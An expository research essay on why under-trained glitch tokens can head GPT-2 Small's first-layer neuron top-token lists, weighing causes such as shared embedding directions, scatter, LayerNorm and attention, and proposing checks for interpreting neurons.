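The token " antagonists" has the most suspicious entry number, among the last 100 of the 50,257 entries, but the tokenizer presumably uses it whenever the word occurs in mid-sentence, unlike the leftover fragment " TheNitrome". How often "enegger" appeared in training depends on whether the tokenizer splits the surname "Schwarzenegger" into pieces. If it does, the fragment appeared whenever a text mentioned the actor.

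Distance from the centroid separates " TheNitrome" from "enegger" and " antagonists" if only the nearest tokens are treated as suspicious. A rule that flagged both extremes would also flag "enegger", the fourth-farthest token in the vocabulary. Comparison with untrained tokens avoids this error, at least when the measure is Euclidean distance. The six unused bytes in Rumbelow and Watkins's list are each about 1.54 or less from the centroid, so their average is too. "enegger" is therefore at least 3.87 from that average, and " TheNitrome" is at most 3.08 from it. The same reasoning doesn't settle the case of " antagonists", or how any of the three would score by cosine distance.

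Nobody appears to have published results from applying the activation and entropy methods to these tokens in GPT-2. *GlitchProber* would probably learn to flag whatever failed its repetition prompt, which could include "enegger". The entropy search would probably give "enegger" a low priority if the model completed the name with high probability, and a high priority if it spread probability over many possible next tokens. Under the three-task definition, " antagonists" could count as a glitch token just because the model miscounted its letters. DeepSeek R1's word-shape rule would likely classify "enegger" as a glitch token because it has no leading space.

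### A definition for neuron analysis

When odd tokens appear at the top of a neuron's list, the reader needs to know whether their embeddings reflect how the tokens are used. Asking the model for a token's spelling or length is a poor test of this, because the letters are not visible in the input and the model has to learn them separately. The embedding of " telescope" can place it close to other words about astronomy, and so provide useful evidence about neuron 508, even if the model can't say that the word has nine letters.

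Some of Tang and colleagues' results suggest that their wider definition captures a real problem with meaning. Their repair method replaces a glitch token with smaller tokens that spell the same string. In passages containing randomly chosen glitch tokens, this made the text that followed about 3.8% more predictable on average. Spelling and counting can't explain that gain, because the task was only to predict ordinary text. However, the average covers all the glitch tokens in the sample, so the gain could come mostly from tokens with bad embeddings, with little or none from tokens that fail only the length task.

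Spelling and counting tests are also impractical for GPT-2 Small. The model can't reliably follow an instruction to repeat a word, so it would probably fail these tests on most of its vocabulary, and they would classify nearly every token as a glitch token.

Land and Bartolo's stricter method is a better choice, but their GPT-2 results cover only the Medium and XL models. Someone would have to run it on GPT-2 Small, with ordinary words and fragments as controls to measure false alarms. The embedding score can find candidates, but it should not be part of the definition if the aim is to explain why glitch tokens rank first for a neuron. A researcher who selected tokens because their embeddings share a direction, and then found that they contribute similarly to a neuron, would partly be rediscovering the selection rule. Low counts in OpenWebText, combined with the model's failure on several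 repetition prompts, would identify the tokens without using their embeddings.

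## Why glitch tokens can rank first for a neuron

No published work explains why glitch tokens head the lists of some neurons in GPT-2 Small. Part of the reason is that the lists rank every vocabulary entry, including those that rarely appeared in training. This explains how glitch tokens can enter a list, but not why they fill the top of it. Glitch tokens might share a direction that aligns with a neuron's input weights, or their contributions might be unusually spread out. The attention heads might give them extra weight, or the neuron might really respond to the kind of text that these strings come from. All four explanations are conjectures for Gibson's neurons, although there is evidence for some of their premises, and more than one could be true.

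### Rare tokens in a ranking of the whole vocabulary

A token's contribution affects the model's predictions only when the token occurs in a text. Suppose 1,000 of GPT-2's 50,257 vocabulary entries, or 2% of the ranking, are under-trained and together make up one in a million tokens of the training text. If " telescope" had a large contribution to the neuron for Commonwealth English, the neuron would tend to fire on American astronomy articles, and training would reduce the contribution to the extent that it made predictions worse. An equally misplaced contribution from a token that never occurs doesn't affect the loss, so training does not correct it. Training still changes the token's embedding in GPT-2, but not in response to how first-layer neurons react to it, so the token's contribution to a neuron is a by-product.

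Other searches over the vocabulary also turn up rare tokens. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) examined prompts that an optimizer had built token by token to produce a chosen output, and found that they contained more tokens that are rare in the training data than natural prompts do. It suggests that this may be because under-trained tokens give the optimizer a stronger signal. Part of the effect may simply be that natural text consists mostly of common tokens, while most of a vocabulary is fairly rare, so any search that ignores frequency will pick more rare tokens than a human writer would.

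A top-token list can include a glitch token by chance. If 2% of the vocabulary is under-trained, a random sample of 50 tokens will contain one under-trained token on average. Chance could therefore explain the single very odd string in the lists for neurons 985 and 2687, but not a list made up of glitch tokens.

### A shared direction

Suppose that embeddings were vectors of length 1 with only three numbers, and leave attention aside for now. Fifty glitch tokens all lie close to (0.98, 0.14, 0.14), and "telescope" is (0, 0.8, 0.6). Their dot products with the input weights of two neurons are:

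| Input weights | Each glitch token, roughly | "telescope" |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 7, 0) | 1.47 | 5.6 |
| (6, 0.5, 0) | 5.95 | 0.4 |

The fifty glitch tokens have almost the same embedding, so they contribute almost equally to any neuron and enter its list of top tokens together or not at all. For example, all fifty rank far below "telescope" for the first neuron and far above it for the second.

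Gibson's selection rule does not prevent this. It rejects a neuron if its 20th largest token contribution is below 5.0, which excludes a neuron with one token at 30 and the rest below 3. But if fifty glitch tokens each contribute about 5.95 and every other token contributes less than 5, the neuron passes, and glitch tokens fill all 50 places in its printed list.

Chance alone would produce a few such cases at most. Suppose a neuron's contributions from ordinary tokens follow a normal distribution, and the clump's shared contribution is one more draw from it. Only about 20 draws in 50,257, or 0.04%, reach the level of the 20th largest ordinary token, so the clump would get that high in about one of the 3,072 first-layer neurons.

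There is some evidence that rare tokens move together during training. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* trained a language model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tracked the embeddings of frequent, medium-frequency and rare tokens in a two-dimensional projection. The rare group, 20% of the vocabulary, separated from the rest first, and the other groups followed.

*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) tested the optimizer's effect on a small language model with 4,096 vocabulary entries, half of which never occurred in the training data. It measured the average score over the whole vocabulary on new text. Under plain gradient descent, the average stayed at its starting value of 0. Under Adam, it fell to −46.83 or −8.45, depending on how quickly older gradients dropped out of Adam's running average. This confirms in a real training run that Adam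 can shift the vocabulary's scores in a way that plain gradient descent can't. However, the model had a separate output table and a bias for each token, which may account for part of the shift. The average also doesn't show whether the unseen tokens' embeddings ended up close together.

In GPT-2 Small, the shared direction faces a difficulty of its own, because the tightest group of likely glitch tokens is close to the centroid. If $c$ is the centroid of $N$ embeddings, then for any neuron with input weights $w$

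$$w \cdot c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t w \cdot E_t .$$

A token exactly at the centroid would have a dot product with each neuron equal to the average over all tokens, which normally puts it near the middle of that neuron's ranking.

The tokens nearest the centroid in GPT-2 Small are 1.53 from it, compared with 3.39 for an average token. If ordinary tokens lay in random directions from the centroid, the 20th largest dot product with $w$ would exceed the average by about 0.41 times the length of $w$. A token at a distance of 1.53 can reach that level only if its direction from the centroid has a cosine similarity of at least 0.27 with $w$. That is more than seven times the typical value for random 768-dimensional vectors, so it would practically never arise by chance, although training might produce it.

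This calculation is rough because real embeddings do not lie in random directions, and the attention heads multiply them by matrices that stretch some directions and shrink others. Still, it suggests that a shared direction alone explains this group poorly. Glitch tokens far from the centroid, such as "soDeliveryDate" and "natureconservancy", do not have the same disadvantage.

If a shared direction is the cause, the same strings should appear in every affected list, with nearly equal contributions. They should also appear together at the bottom of the lists for neurons whose weights point in the opposite direction. Gibson's main text describes a selection rule based on absolute values, which would also include some of those neurons.

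### Scattered contributions

Untrained embeddings might instead differ so much from one another that their contributions vary more than those of ordinary tokens. Some contributions would then be extremely high and others extremely low, and only the extremes appear in a list.

How widely glitch tokens' contributions must vary to reach the top of the list depends on how many glitch tokens there are. Under a normal distribution, the 20th largest of 50,257 ordinary contributions is about 3.35 standard deviations above the average, while the 20th largest of 1,000 glitch-token contributions is only about 2.05 standard deviations above theirs. If both groups have the same average, these two values are equal when the glitch tokens' standard deviation is 3.35/2.05, or about 1.6, times as large. The two groups would then have roughly equal shares of the top of the list. For glitch tokens to take 45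 of the top 50 places, their standard deviation would have to be about 2.2 times as large.

The required spread rises quickly as the number of glitch tokens falls. If there are 200, the 20th largest value is only 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so the spread would have to be 2.6 times as great. With 50, close to the number that Land and Bartolo confirmed in GPT-2 Medium, it would have to be about 13 times as great. Scatter is therefore a plausible cause only if there are many more under-trained tokens than the strictest test indicates.

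In models with separate input and output tables, the input embedding of an unseen token keeps its random starting direction, which could make the contributions of unseen tokens to a neuron more spread out. Trained embeddings usually have a part in common, which adds about the same amount to every token's contribution and so doesn't increase the spread. Random embeddings lack this part, so after rescaling they differ more from one another than trained embeddings do. If the average cosine similarity between trained embeddings were about 0.63, the contributions of random embeddings would have 1.6 times the spread for a neuron with random weights. However, real neurons have weights that follow differences among trained tokens, which would increase the spread of those tokens' contributions and reduce or reverse the effect.

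*GlitchProber* found scattered values in the MLP layers of Qwen-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, as it had in Llama 2. All three models have separate input and output embedding tables. But the values were measured while the models ran, after attention and earlier layers had influenced them, so they don't show that the embeddings themselves cause the scatter.

In GPT-2 Small, scatter doesn't explain the tokens nearest the average embedding, because they are closer to it than ordinary tokens are and are also close to one another. Scatter could still apply to tokens farther out.

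A general increase in spread would also put glitch tokens at the top and bottom of most neurons' lists, with different strings in each, whereas Gibson reports that most neurons above the threshold have a recognizable topic. Increased spread could still explain this if topic tokens usually have even larger contributions and glitch tokens come first only when a neuron has no strong topic. Even then, some glitch tokens should appear slightly further down in many of the other lists.

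### How LayerNorm changes the effect of length

The length of an embedding directly affects its dot product with a neuron's weights, but LayerNorm removes much of that effect before the attention heads use the embedding. If LayerNorm acted on the token embedding alone, it would give every embedding a length of 27.7. It would scale up short embeddings the most, multiplying one of length 2 by about 14 and one of length 6 by less than 5.

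GPT-2 adds the position embedding first. Beyond roughly the first hundred positions, its length is about 3.35, and it is nearly at right angles to the token embeddings. LayerNorm then rescales the sum of the two vectors. For a token embedding of length $|E|$, the token's part of the result has a length of about

$$27.7 \times \frac{|E|}{\sqrt{|E|^2 + 3.35^2}} .$$

The table gives some values, ignoring LayerNorm's gain and bias. The last column compares two tokens at the same position whose own embeddings are at right angles:

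| Length of the token embedding | Token's part after LayerNorm | Position's part after LayerNorm | Cosine similarity of two such tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.2 | 23.8 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 24.2 | 13.5 | 0.24 |

The shortest embedding is a third as long as the longest before LayerNorm and 59% as long after it. LayerNorm thus narrows the gap in GPT-2, but the position embedding keeps it from closing completely. The position embedding also makes tokens with short embeddings more alike, because the position vector they share makes up more of what the heads receive. This could bring clustered glitch tokens closer together. However, it would affect common words too, and the gain of the first LayerNorm partly offsets the effect by scaling down the dimensions in which position embeddings are large.

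The effect is reversed for glitch tokens with long embeddings. *Traveling Words* (2023) reports an average length of 3.959 for GPT-2's token embeddings, with "SPONSORED" and "soDeliveryDate" among the longest and "for", "an", "on" and "in" among the shortest. Tokens like "soDeliveryDate" have a large advantage in any list that uses the raw embeddings, such as an output list. LayerNorm removes most of this advantage in Gibson's input lists.

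Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, dealt with length in a related ranking for GPT-2 Small. They ranked tokens for attention heads rather than neurons, using GPT-2's embedding table. The score for token $t$ is

$$\left\| P\,\frac{E_t - c}{\|E_t - c\|} \right\| ,$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto the directions that a head reads from or writes to. Dividing by the distance from the centroid gives every token the same length. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that normalizing makes less interpretable tokens smaller, which implies that many of these tokens had long vectors to begin with. For glitch tokens near the centroid, their formula would have the opposite effect. It would enlarge a token at a distance of 1.53 by 2.2 times as much as an average token.

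Many newer models add no position embedding, so only a small constant limits how much LayerNorm scales up short embeddings. LayerNorm adds this constant, 0.00001 in GPT-2, to the variance of a vector's numbers, then divides by the square root of the result. The constant prevents division by zero and has almost no effect on vectors of the usual length.

In a model without position embeddings, an unseen token's random embedding can reach the first layer at nearly full strength unless weight decay has shrunk it severely. Suppose the model uses the same constant and the embedding's numbers start with a standard deviation of 0.02. If weight decay leaves 55% of their size, their variance is about 0.00012, much larger than the constant, and the embedding has 96% of the standard length after normalization. If weight decay leaves only 5%, the variance is 0.000001, a tenth of the constant, and the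 embedding has only 30% of the standard length.

Some rare tokens in other models do have short embeddings. *BPE Gets Picky* (2024), which proposes a way to remove leftover fragments during tokenizer training, found two groups of tokens with very short embeddings, the first made up of rare tokens and the second of the most frequent ones.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) keeps every token embedding at length 1 throughout training. In a model with 181 million parameters, this worked slightly better than letting the lengths vary. If glitch tokens still ranked first in such a model, the length of their embeddings couldn't be the reason.

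### Extra attention

Attention can also make a large contribution. Gibson's formula multiplies each head's dot product with the neuron's weights by the token's content factor, which grows exponentially with the token's attention score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one head matters and that LayerNorm's scale is 1. "Telescope" gets the usual amount of attention and has a dot product of 5, so it contributes 5. A glitch token has a dot product of only 0.6, but its attention score is 2.3 higher, which makes its content factor ten times as large, so it contributes 6.

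Extra attention would also explain how a token near the centroid can rank high. If the average dot product for a neuron is 1, such a token should also have a dot product of about 1, which would normally put it near the middle of the ranking. A content factor six times the usual one raises its contribution to about 6 and moves it up the ranking, because the factor multiplies the whole dot product, including the part that all tokens share.

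The premise is that the heads give glitch tokens unusually high scores. Nobody seems to have published these scores for the six heads, but training would not have corrected the scores of tokens that never occur in it. The same heads have a very high content factor for the marker that separates documents in GPT-2's training text. The marker draws so much attention that it noticeably weakens the effect of the other tokens for about the first 50 positions of a text. But it is common in training, so the model may have learned to use it this way.

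In larger models, *GlitchProber* found different attention values for glitch tokens and normal tokens. In Qwen-7B-Chat, values were mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens but concentrated between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. The difference was much smaller in Mistral-7B-Instruct, where typical values were about 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens. These results make extra attention to glitch tokens plausible in general, but they can't show whether six particular heads in GPT-2 Small attend more to them when the current token is " the".

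The published lists limit how large the effect can be. A token has the same content factors for every neuron, so a very high one would enlarge its contributions to thousands of neurons, and the same glitch tokens should appear at the top of many lists and the bottom of many others. Since most of the selected neurons have a clear topic at the top, extra attention is more likely to help when a neuron's weights already favour the glitch tokens. A content factor about 2.2 times the usual one, or a score about 0.8 higher, would make up for the shorter distance of tokens near the centroid.

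### Neurons that respond to unusual text

Alternatively, the lists may be right and the neurons may respond to product data, crash logs or other machine-readable text. A neuron can't have learned this from a string that never occurred in training, but it could have learned it from similar strings that do occur in web text, such as "catentry" and "UCHIJ". If the embeddings of unseen tokens point in a similar direction to the embeddings of these strings, a neuron that learned to respond to the strings will also have high contributions from the unseen tokens.

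One objection is that machine-readable text is full of common tokens, such as brackets, numbers and "http", so these should be in the list too. The list for neuron 28, which responds to programming, does include "int", "const", "struct" and "//".

However, a neuron that works like a naive Bayes classifier could rank the rare strings first for a good reason. Such a classifier weights each token by the natural logarithm of how much more often it occurs in one kind of text than in others. If closing brackets are twice as common in crash logs as elsewhere, they get a weight of 0.7. If "UCHIJ" is 1,000 times as common there, it gets a weight of 6.9. Closing brackets would still affect the neuron more often because they are much more common overall.

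The main weakness of this explanation is that the model needs enough examples to learn such a weight. The explanation fits tokens that occur a few hundred or a few thousand times much better than tokens that never occur. The clump near the centroid includes bytes that UTF-8 never uses, so ordinary text could not have taught a neuron to respond to them directly. However, some neurons in language models track token frequency, so a neuron might respond to rarity in general. Unseen tokens would then rank high because they resemble rare ones.

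If a neuron of this kind has a real function, it should activate on machine-readable text or on passages with many rare tokens, even with every glitch token removed, but not on ordinary prose. A shared direction, scatter or extra attention alone would not predict this pattern.

### Testing the explanations

No direct test of these explanations on GPT-2 Small appears to exist. The closest published evidence comes from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, which tries to split a neuron's weights into several directions that each have a clear meaning. It rotates the weight vector until the scores of all vocabulary tokens have high kurtosis, meaning that a few extreme values dominate the distribution. The study excludes known glitch tokens from this search because their "extreme norms act as degenerate attractors".

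A clump of glitch tokens can raise kurtosis a great deal. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. If 50 of 50,257 tokens score ten standard deviations above the average of the rest, the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 11. A search for high kurtosis can therefore find glitch tokens instead of a meaningful topic.

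The study used Gemma-2-2B, which has tied embeddings, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate input and output embedding tables. Its method starts from raw dot products with the output table, so a token's score scales with the length of its embedding. The method also changes the neuron's weights during the search. The study excluded glitch tokens, which is good evidence that they can dominate a search near a neuron's weights, but this doesn't show that they rank first for the original neuron or that length matters as much in Gibson's lists.

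For GPT-2 Small, two changes to Gibson's calculation would separate most of the explanations. A researcher would first need a list of confirmed glitch tokens, chosen without using their embeddings. The table shows what should happen to these tokens in an affected neuron's list if a single cause is responsible:

| Change to the calculation | Shared direction | Scatter | Extra attention |
|---|---|---|---|
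| Replace each glitch token's embedding with the average of all of them | They stay at the top | They drop | They probably stay |
| Give every token the same content factor | They stay at the top | They stay | They drop |

Both changes need only the model's weights and the calibration text, so they would take little more time than the original calculation. Testing for a real function requires running the model on suitable texts. A mixture of causes would give less clear results. For example, if both changes made the glitch tokens drop in the ranking, those tokens might have different embeddings and also get extra attention.

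A small training experiment could show how the cause depends on the model's design. *MUTANT* (2025), a study of tokenizers for several languages, has already used part of this method, though it didn't examine neurons. It gave models with tied embeddings a few dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data, and used them as the reference tokens in Land and Bartolo's embedding score.

One could add a hundred such dummy tokens to two models that are identical except that one has tied embeddings and the other has separate tables, then calculate input and output lists for their neurons. In the tied model, training updates from the output should give the dummy tokens a shared direction, so they should appear in groups in both input and output lists. In the model with separate tables, they should appear in groups only in the output lists. Their input embeddings would keep different random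 directions, so any that appeared in an input list should do so separately, as scatter predicts.

In either design, attention heads could give extra attention to tokens that never occur, since neither design trains the heads on them. A neuron's response to glitch tokens could also serve a real function in either design, but its response to the dummy tokens could not. If dummy tokens filled a neuron's list of top tokens, this would show that a token can rank first without the neuron ever having responded to it in training.

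## What a top-token list shows about a neuron

Labeling neuron 508 "astronomy" from its top tokens requires three assumptions. The calculation must be accurate, so that "telescope" does raise the neuron's pre-activation on later words. The tokens must occur in real text, or their contributions have no effect. The top tokens must also be representative of the rest, because a list of 50 covers only 0.1% of GPT-2's vocabulary and even a passage about astronomy consists mostly of other words.

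Words outside a neuron's top-token list can affect its pre-activation more than the words in it. Suppose that the heads weight 100 tokens equally, and that two of these are in the neuron's list, with a contribution of 6 each. Together they add 0.12 to the pre-activation. If the other 98 have an average contribution of 0.3 in news reports and −0.3 in fiction, they add or subtract about 0.29. The neuron would then separate news from fiction more sharply than it separates astronomy from other subjects, and a reader couldn't tell this from its list.

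Glitch tokens break the assumption that the listed tokens occur in real text. If all the under-trained tokens together make up one in a million tokens of text, about one in 20,000 stretches of 50 tokens contains one. The other two assumptions are also doubtful, because nobody has checked the calculation for these tokens, and their contributions may be a poor guide to those of the ordinary words further down the list.

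### Three meanings of "spurious"

It is tempting to call a list of glitch tokens spurious, but the word could mean several things, and each needs a different check:

| Problem | What has gone wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalculated | The formula gives the wrong contribution | Put the token into a text and measure what the heads add |
| Idle | The contribution is right, but the token hardly ever occurs | Count the token in a large body of text |
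| Misleading | The contribution is right and the token occurs, but the label is wrong | Predict the neuron's activations on new text |

Gibson's validation on OpenWebText hardly tests whether the contributions of glitch tokens were calculated correctly. The token "assetsadobe" never occurs in OpenWebText, so the correlation would be the same even if its calculated contribution were wrong by a factor of ten.

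There is also reason to doubt the formula here because it treats each head's total as a constant, which works only if no single token attracts much of the attention. Suppose a glitch token has ten times the usual content factor and stands at a position with a factor of 0.02. It raises the head's total from 1 to 1.18, so its real effect is 15% smaller than the formula predicts. If the token fills ten such positions, the total rises to 2.8 and the real effect is 64% smaller. The real effect is limited because a head's attention weights add up to 1, but the formula has no such limit. So if glitch tokens rank first because they get extra attention, the formula exaggerates their effect, especially in text that repeats them. A researcher could measure the error by inserting "assetsadobe" at several places before " the" in an ordinary passage.

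A glitch token on a neuron's top-token list accurately reflects the model's weights, and the neuron would respond if somebody typed the token. A researcher who wants to know why GPT-2 behaves strangely on "assetsadobe" might find such a list very useful, but it doesn't describe what the neuron does on ordinary text.

A top-token list can also mislead when all its numbers are correct. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines six neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer that have large output weights but barely change the relative scores of the output tokens. A singular value decomposition splits the output table into 768 directions. Roughly the last dozen have almost no effect on any token's score, and the six neurons write almost exclusively to these. This makes the final vector longer, so the final LayerNorm shrinks everything else in it, which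 brings the token scores closer together and makes the model less confident.

Neuron 2378 has a large effect when a passage repeats itself and the model can predict each word with near certainty. When Stolfo and colleagues kept the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. Sorting the neuron's 50,257 output values, one per token, will always produce a top-token list, but this list would rank tokens by tiny differences that have almost nothing to do with how the neuron works.

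### Top examples from different datasets

Lists made from activations can mislead even without glitch tokens. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words. They found the sentences that activated a neuron most in each of four datasets. For neuron 221, the top sentences suggest a different concept in each of three datasets. A researcher who used only one of these three would have had a plausible label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

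Annotators examined 25 neurons in this way and found about 2.5 patterns per neuron. They also reported a pattern in 14% of the sets of random sentences, so readers evidently see some patterns that aren't there. With four sets per neuron, that rate would produce only about 0.6 false patterns per neuron, which can't account for the whole result.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to the narrowness of common text collections, each of which covers only a small part of the possible English sentences. In a simplified case, suppose a neuron adds two numbers, one that is high for recipes with sugar and one that is high for sports reports with penalties. Only the first number varies in a collection of recipes, so the top examples are all desserts, while in a collection of sports reports they are all penalty shoot-outs. Both lists are accurate,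 but neither shows that the neuron computes a sum. The illusion also appeared when the researchers replaced single neurons with weighted combinations of neurons, so it doesn't result simply from choosing the wrong unit to study.

Gibson cites this illusion as a reason to work from the weights. Neuron 704 is a good example, because the method found it without any record of it firing. Changing the calibration text changes six constants, while changing the corpus may change every example in an activation list.

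Working from the weights removes one source of bias but introduces another, because a ranking of the vocabulary depends on the text that OpenAI used to build the tokenizer. Strings like "assetsadobe" are artefacts of that text.

It also doesn't stop readers from seeing patterns in noise, as DeepSeek R1 may have done when it gave neuron 1382 a medical label. Nobody seems to have measured how often R1 finds a topic in a meaningless list. A control like the one Bolukbasi and colleagues used would be easy to add by mixing lists of 50 random vocabulary entries with the real ones. If R1 gave topics to 14% of the random lists, for example, a topic label alone would be weak evidence that a neuron has a topic.

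### When the extremes don't describe the middle

Gibson pointed out a different problem using neuron 1621. Its top tokens include the years 1917, 1918, 1942, 1943 and 1944, which suggest the two world wars. They also include "Sherman", which Gibson took to be the American Civil War general, but Sherman was also an American tank in the Second World War, so the token may fit the years. The bottom tokens made Gibson suspect that the neuron computes a difference, roughly "war" minus "21st century". In that case, the two ends of the ranking wouldn't necessarily describe the tokens in between.

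With invented scores, the difference might work like this:

| Token | War | 21st century | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1943" | 5 | −3 | 8 |
| "telegraph" | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| "Iraq" | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| "smartphone" | 0 | 5 | −5 |

"1943" comes first because it is extreme in both respects. An article about the invasion of Iraq would barely affect the neuron, and one about telegraphs would raise its activation three times as much per token. A reader who saw only the top of this ranking would expect the neuron to respond to war, but that label fails on the tokens that separate the two parts.

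The same could be true of a neuron with glitch tokens at the top. If these tokens' contributions come from a direction they share, the neuron may still rank the ordinary words below them by a clear topic. Gibson suggested that a method such as singular value decomposition might split a neuron's contributions into simpler parts. For a glitch list, it would be useful to check whether anything remains after removing the part that the glitch tokens share.

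### Neurons that affect rare tokens

Some neurons do have a function that involves rare tokens, so an odd list isn't always an accident. Stolfo and colleagues describe what they call token frequency neurons, which shift the scores of all output tokens according to how common the tokens are. If $p_t$ is the frequency of token $t$ in the training text, its place on this scale is

$$v_t = \log p_t - \text{mean}(\log p) ,$$

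where the mean covers the whole vocabulary. A token frequency neuron changes each token's score roughly in proportion to $v_t$.

To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the measurement while undoing the part of the change that ran along the frequency scale. If $l$ is the original vector of scores and $l'$ the vector after the intervention, the corrected scores are

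$$\tilde{l} = l' + \frac{(l - l') \cdot v}{|v|^2}\, v .$$

If this correction removes most of the neuron's effect, the neuron mainly makes common tokens more likely and rare ones less likely, or the reverse. Researchers have found such neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M, an open model with published training text, and in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small.

Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This makes the model less confident and brings its predictions closer to the frequencies of tokens in text. According to Stolfo and colleagues, the predictions move closer to those frequencies because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

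The output list of a neuron like this could easily consist of glitch tokens. Suppose that the average of $\log p$ is −14 and that the neuron changes each score by $-0.1\,v_t$. A token that makes up one in 100 tokens of text has a $v_t$ of 9.4, so its score falls by 0.94. For a token that makes up one in ten million, $v_t$ is −2.1 and the score rises by 0.21. For one in ten billion, $v_t$ is −9.0 and the score rises by 0.90. If the pattern extends that far, the rarest entries in the vocabulary would come first. The list would be correct, but a reader who looked for meaning in its strings would miss that the neuron also adjusts the scores of tens of thousands of ordinary words.

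*Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) looked more directly for neurons that matter for rare tokens. It too fixed last-layer neurons at their average activations, using about 25,000 tokens of web text, and measured the change in loss on tokens from the less frequent half of the vocabulary. In Pythia 410M, 1.7% of the neurons had exceptionally large effects, while 87.4% had very little effect. The measure ignores whether the loss rose or fell, so a large effect doesn't by itself mean the neuron improves predictions.

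The study's figures for GPT-2 Small give little support to its further claim that these neurons tend to fire together. The average correlation between activations was 0.017 among neurons that promote rare tokens, 0.019 among those that suppress them, and 0.017 among randomly chosen neurons. In GPT-2 Large, both rare-token groups had slightly lower correlations than the random group. The groups' weights differ more clearly, with a few directions accounting for more of the total in rare-token neurons than in random ones.

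A later study, *Distributed Specialization* (2025), argues that rare-token neurons are scattered through the network rather than forming a separate module, and that their degree of specialization depends on context. If so, there may be no sharp boundary between neurons that respond to rare tokens and neurons that don't, and an all-or-nothing category such as R1's "glitch neuron" may be too crude.

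None of this work shows that a neuron detects glitch tokens in its input. Liu and colleagues kept only correctly spelled English words, which excludes strings such as "assetsadobe". Both they and Stolfo and colleagues chose neurons in the last layer by their effect on the next token. A neuron may promote rare words after ordinary ones, for instance when "She was suffering from" could be followed by any of several hundred diseases. Its output list would then contain rare tokens even though its input list contained common ones. Gibson's lists, by contrast, describe the input to first-layer neurons.

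A researcher could test whether a first-layer neuron tracks rarity by plotting each token's contribution against its frequency in OpenWebText. If contributions rise steadily as frequency falls, even among ordinary words, glitch tokens may rank first because they are at the rare end of that trend. If ordinary words show no trend and only the glitch tokens stand out, the neuron probably doesn't track rarity.

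### Checking a list step by step

Nobody has published a list made up of glitch tokens, but neuron 257 is a good case for testing a checking procedure. R1 labeled it "Game Mechanics and RPG Elements" and described its list as coherent. About a dozen of the 50 tokens clearly fit the label, including "Quest", "equipped", "cooldown", "Damage", "Healing" and "inventory". About as many would suit program logs or configuration files: "Exec", "Error", "Warning", "Thread", "alias", "Entity", "initialized", a row of equals signs, `[/` and the suspicious string `"]=>`. The neuron may respond to games, to machine-readable text, or to something that includes both, such as the item databases that players compile.

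Marking the suspect tokens requires a list of confirmed glitch tokens, fixed in advance. For neuron 257, `"]=>` is the obvious candidate because it is so rare in OpenWebText. The row of equals signs looks just as strange, but the model has probably seen it many times because writers of plain text often use such rows as dividers. "urrency" and "amina" are presumably the ends of "currency" and "stamina", and both support R1's label. Judging by appearance would remove all four. A repetition test also misclassifies some tokens, especially with a model this small.

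**A researcher can rank the tokens again without the glitch tokens.** This doesn't change any other token's contribution, so the remaining tokens move up. For neuron 257, the 51st token enters the list and the label stays the same. The new ranking would be much more informative for a list made up of glitch tokens. The next 50 tokens might have a clear topic, in which case the glitch tokens were only hiding it, or their contributions might drop sharply and show no pattern. The researcher should also apply Gibson's threshold again. If 45 glitch tokens and only ten ordinary tokens have contributions above 5.0, the neuron passes only because of the glitch tokens.

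Deleting strings like `"]=>` from the list would hide a neuron that really detects garbage text. If neuron 257 responds to machine-readable text, `"]=>` is some of the best evidence for it, and deleting such strings makes the games label look stronger than it is. The researcher should therefore keep the rankings with and without these strings.

**Weight the tokens by how often they occur.** If tokens were independent draws from a body of text, the amount that token $t$ adds to the variation in the heads' effect on the neuron would be proportional to

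$$f_t\,(c_t - \bar{c})^2 ,$$

where $f_t$ is the token's frequency, $c_t$ its contribution, and $\bar{c}$ the average contribution weighted by frequency. The actual values for neuron 257 are unpublished, so the numbers here are invented:

| Token | Occurrences per million tokens | Contribution minus average | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"]=>` | 0.001 | 6 | 0.036 |
| "Error" | 20 | 7 | 980 |
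| " the" | 50,000 | 0.2 | 2,000 |

The order of the first two tokens doesn't depend on the invented numbers. "Error" is surely far more common than `"]=>`, and if the published list is in descending order, its contribution is at least as large, because it is 14th and `"]=>` is 47th.

In the third row, " the" has a negligible contribution but ranks above "Error" because it is so common. The drawback of this ranking is that stop words can appear above the tokens that indicate a neuron's topic. It can also hide a garbage detector, because strings from product data and crash logs tend to occur in bulk on a few pages. Their average frequency over a whole corpus is therefore tiny. Comparing frequencies in different kinds of text works better. A token that is rare overall but makes up 2% of server logs could be very important for a neuron that recognizes logs.

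A histogram of all 50,257 contributions, with the suspect tokens in another colour, would show whether those tokens form a separate clump, spread out at both ends, or continue a smooth tail of ordinary words. Reading random samples from the middle of the ranking would help with cases like neuron 1621. OpenAI's Neuron viewer, as described in *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), does something similar for activations by showing examples from several ranges, such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%. It also lists the top tokens for a neuron's input and output weights.

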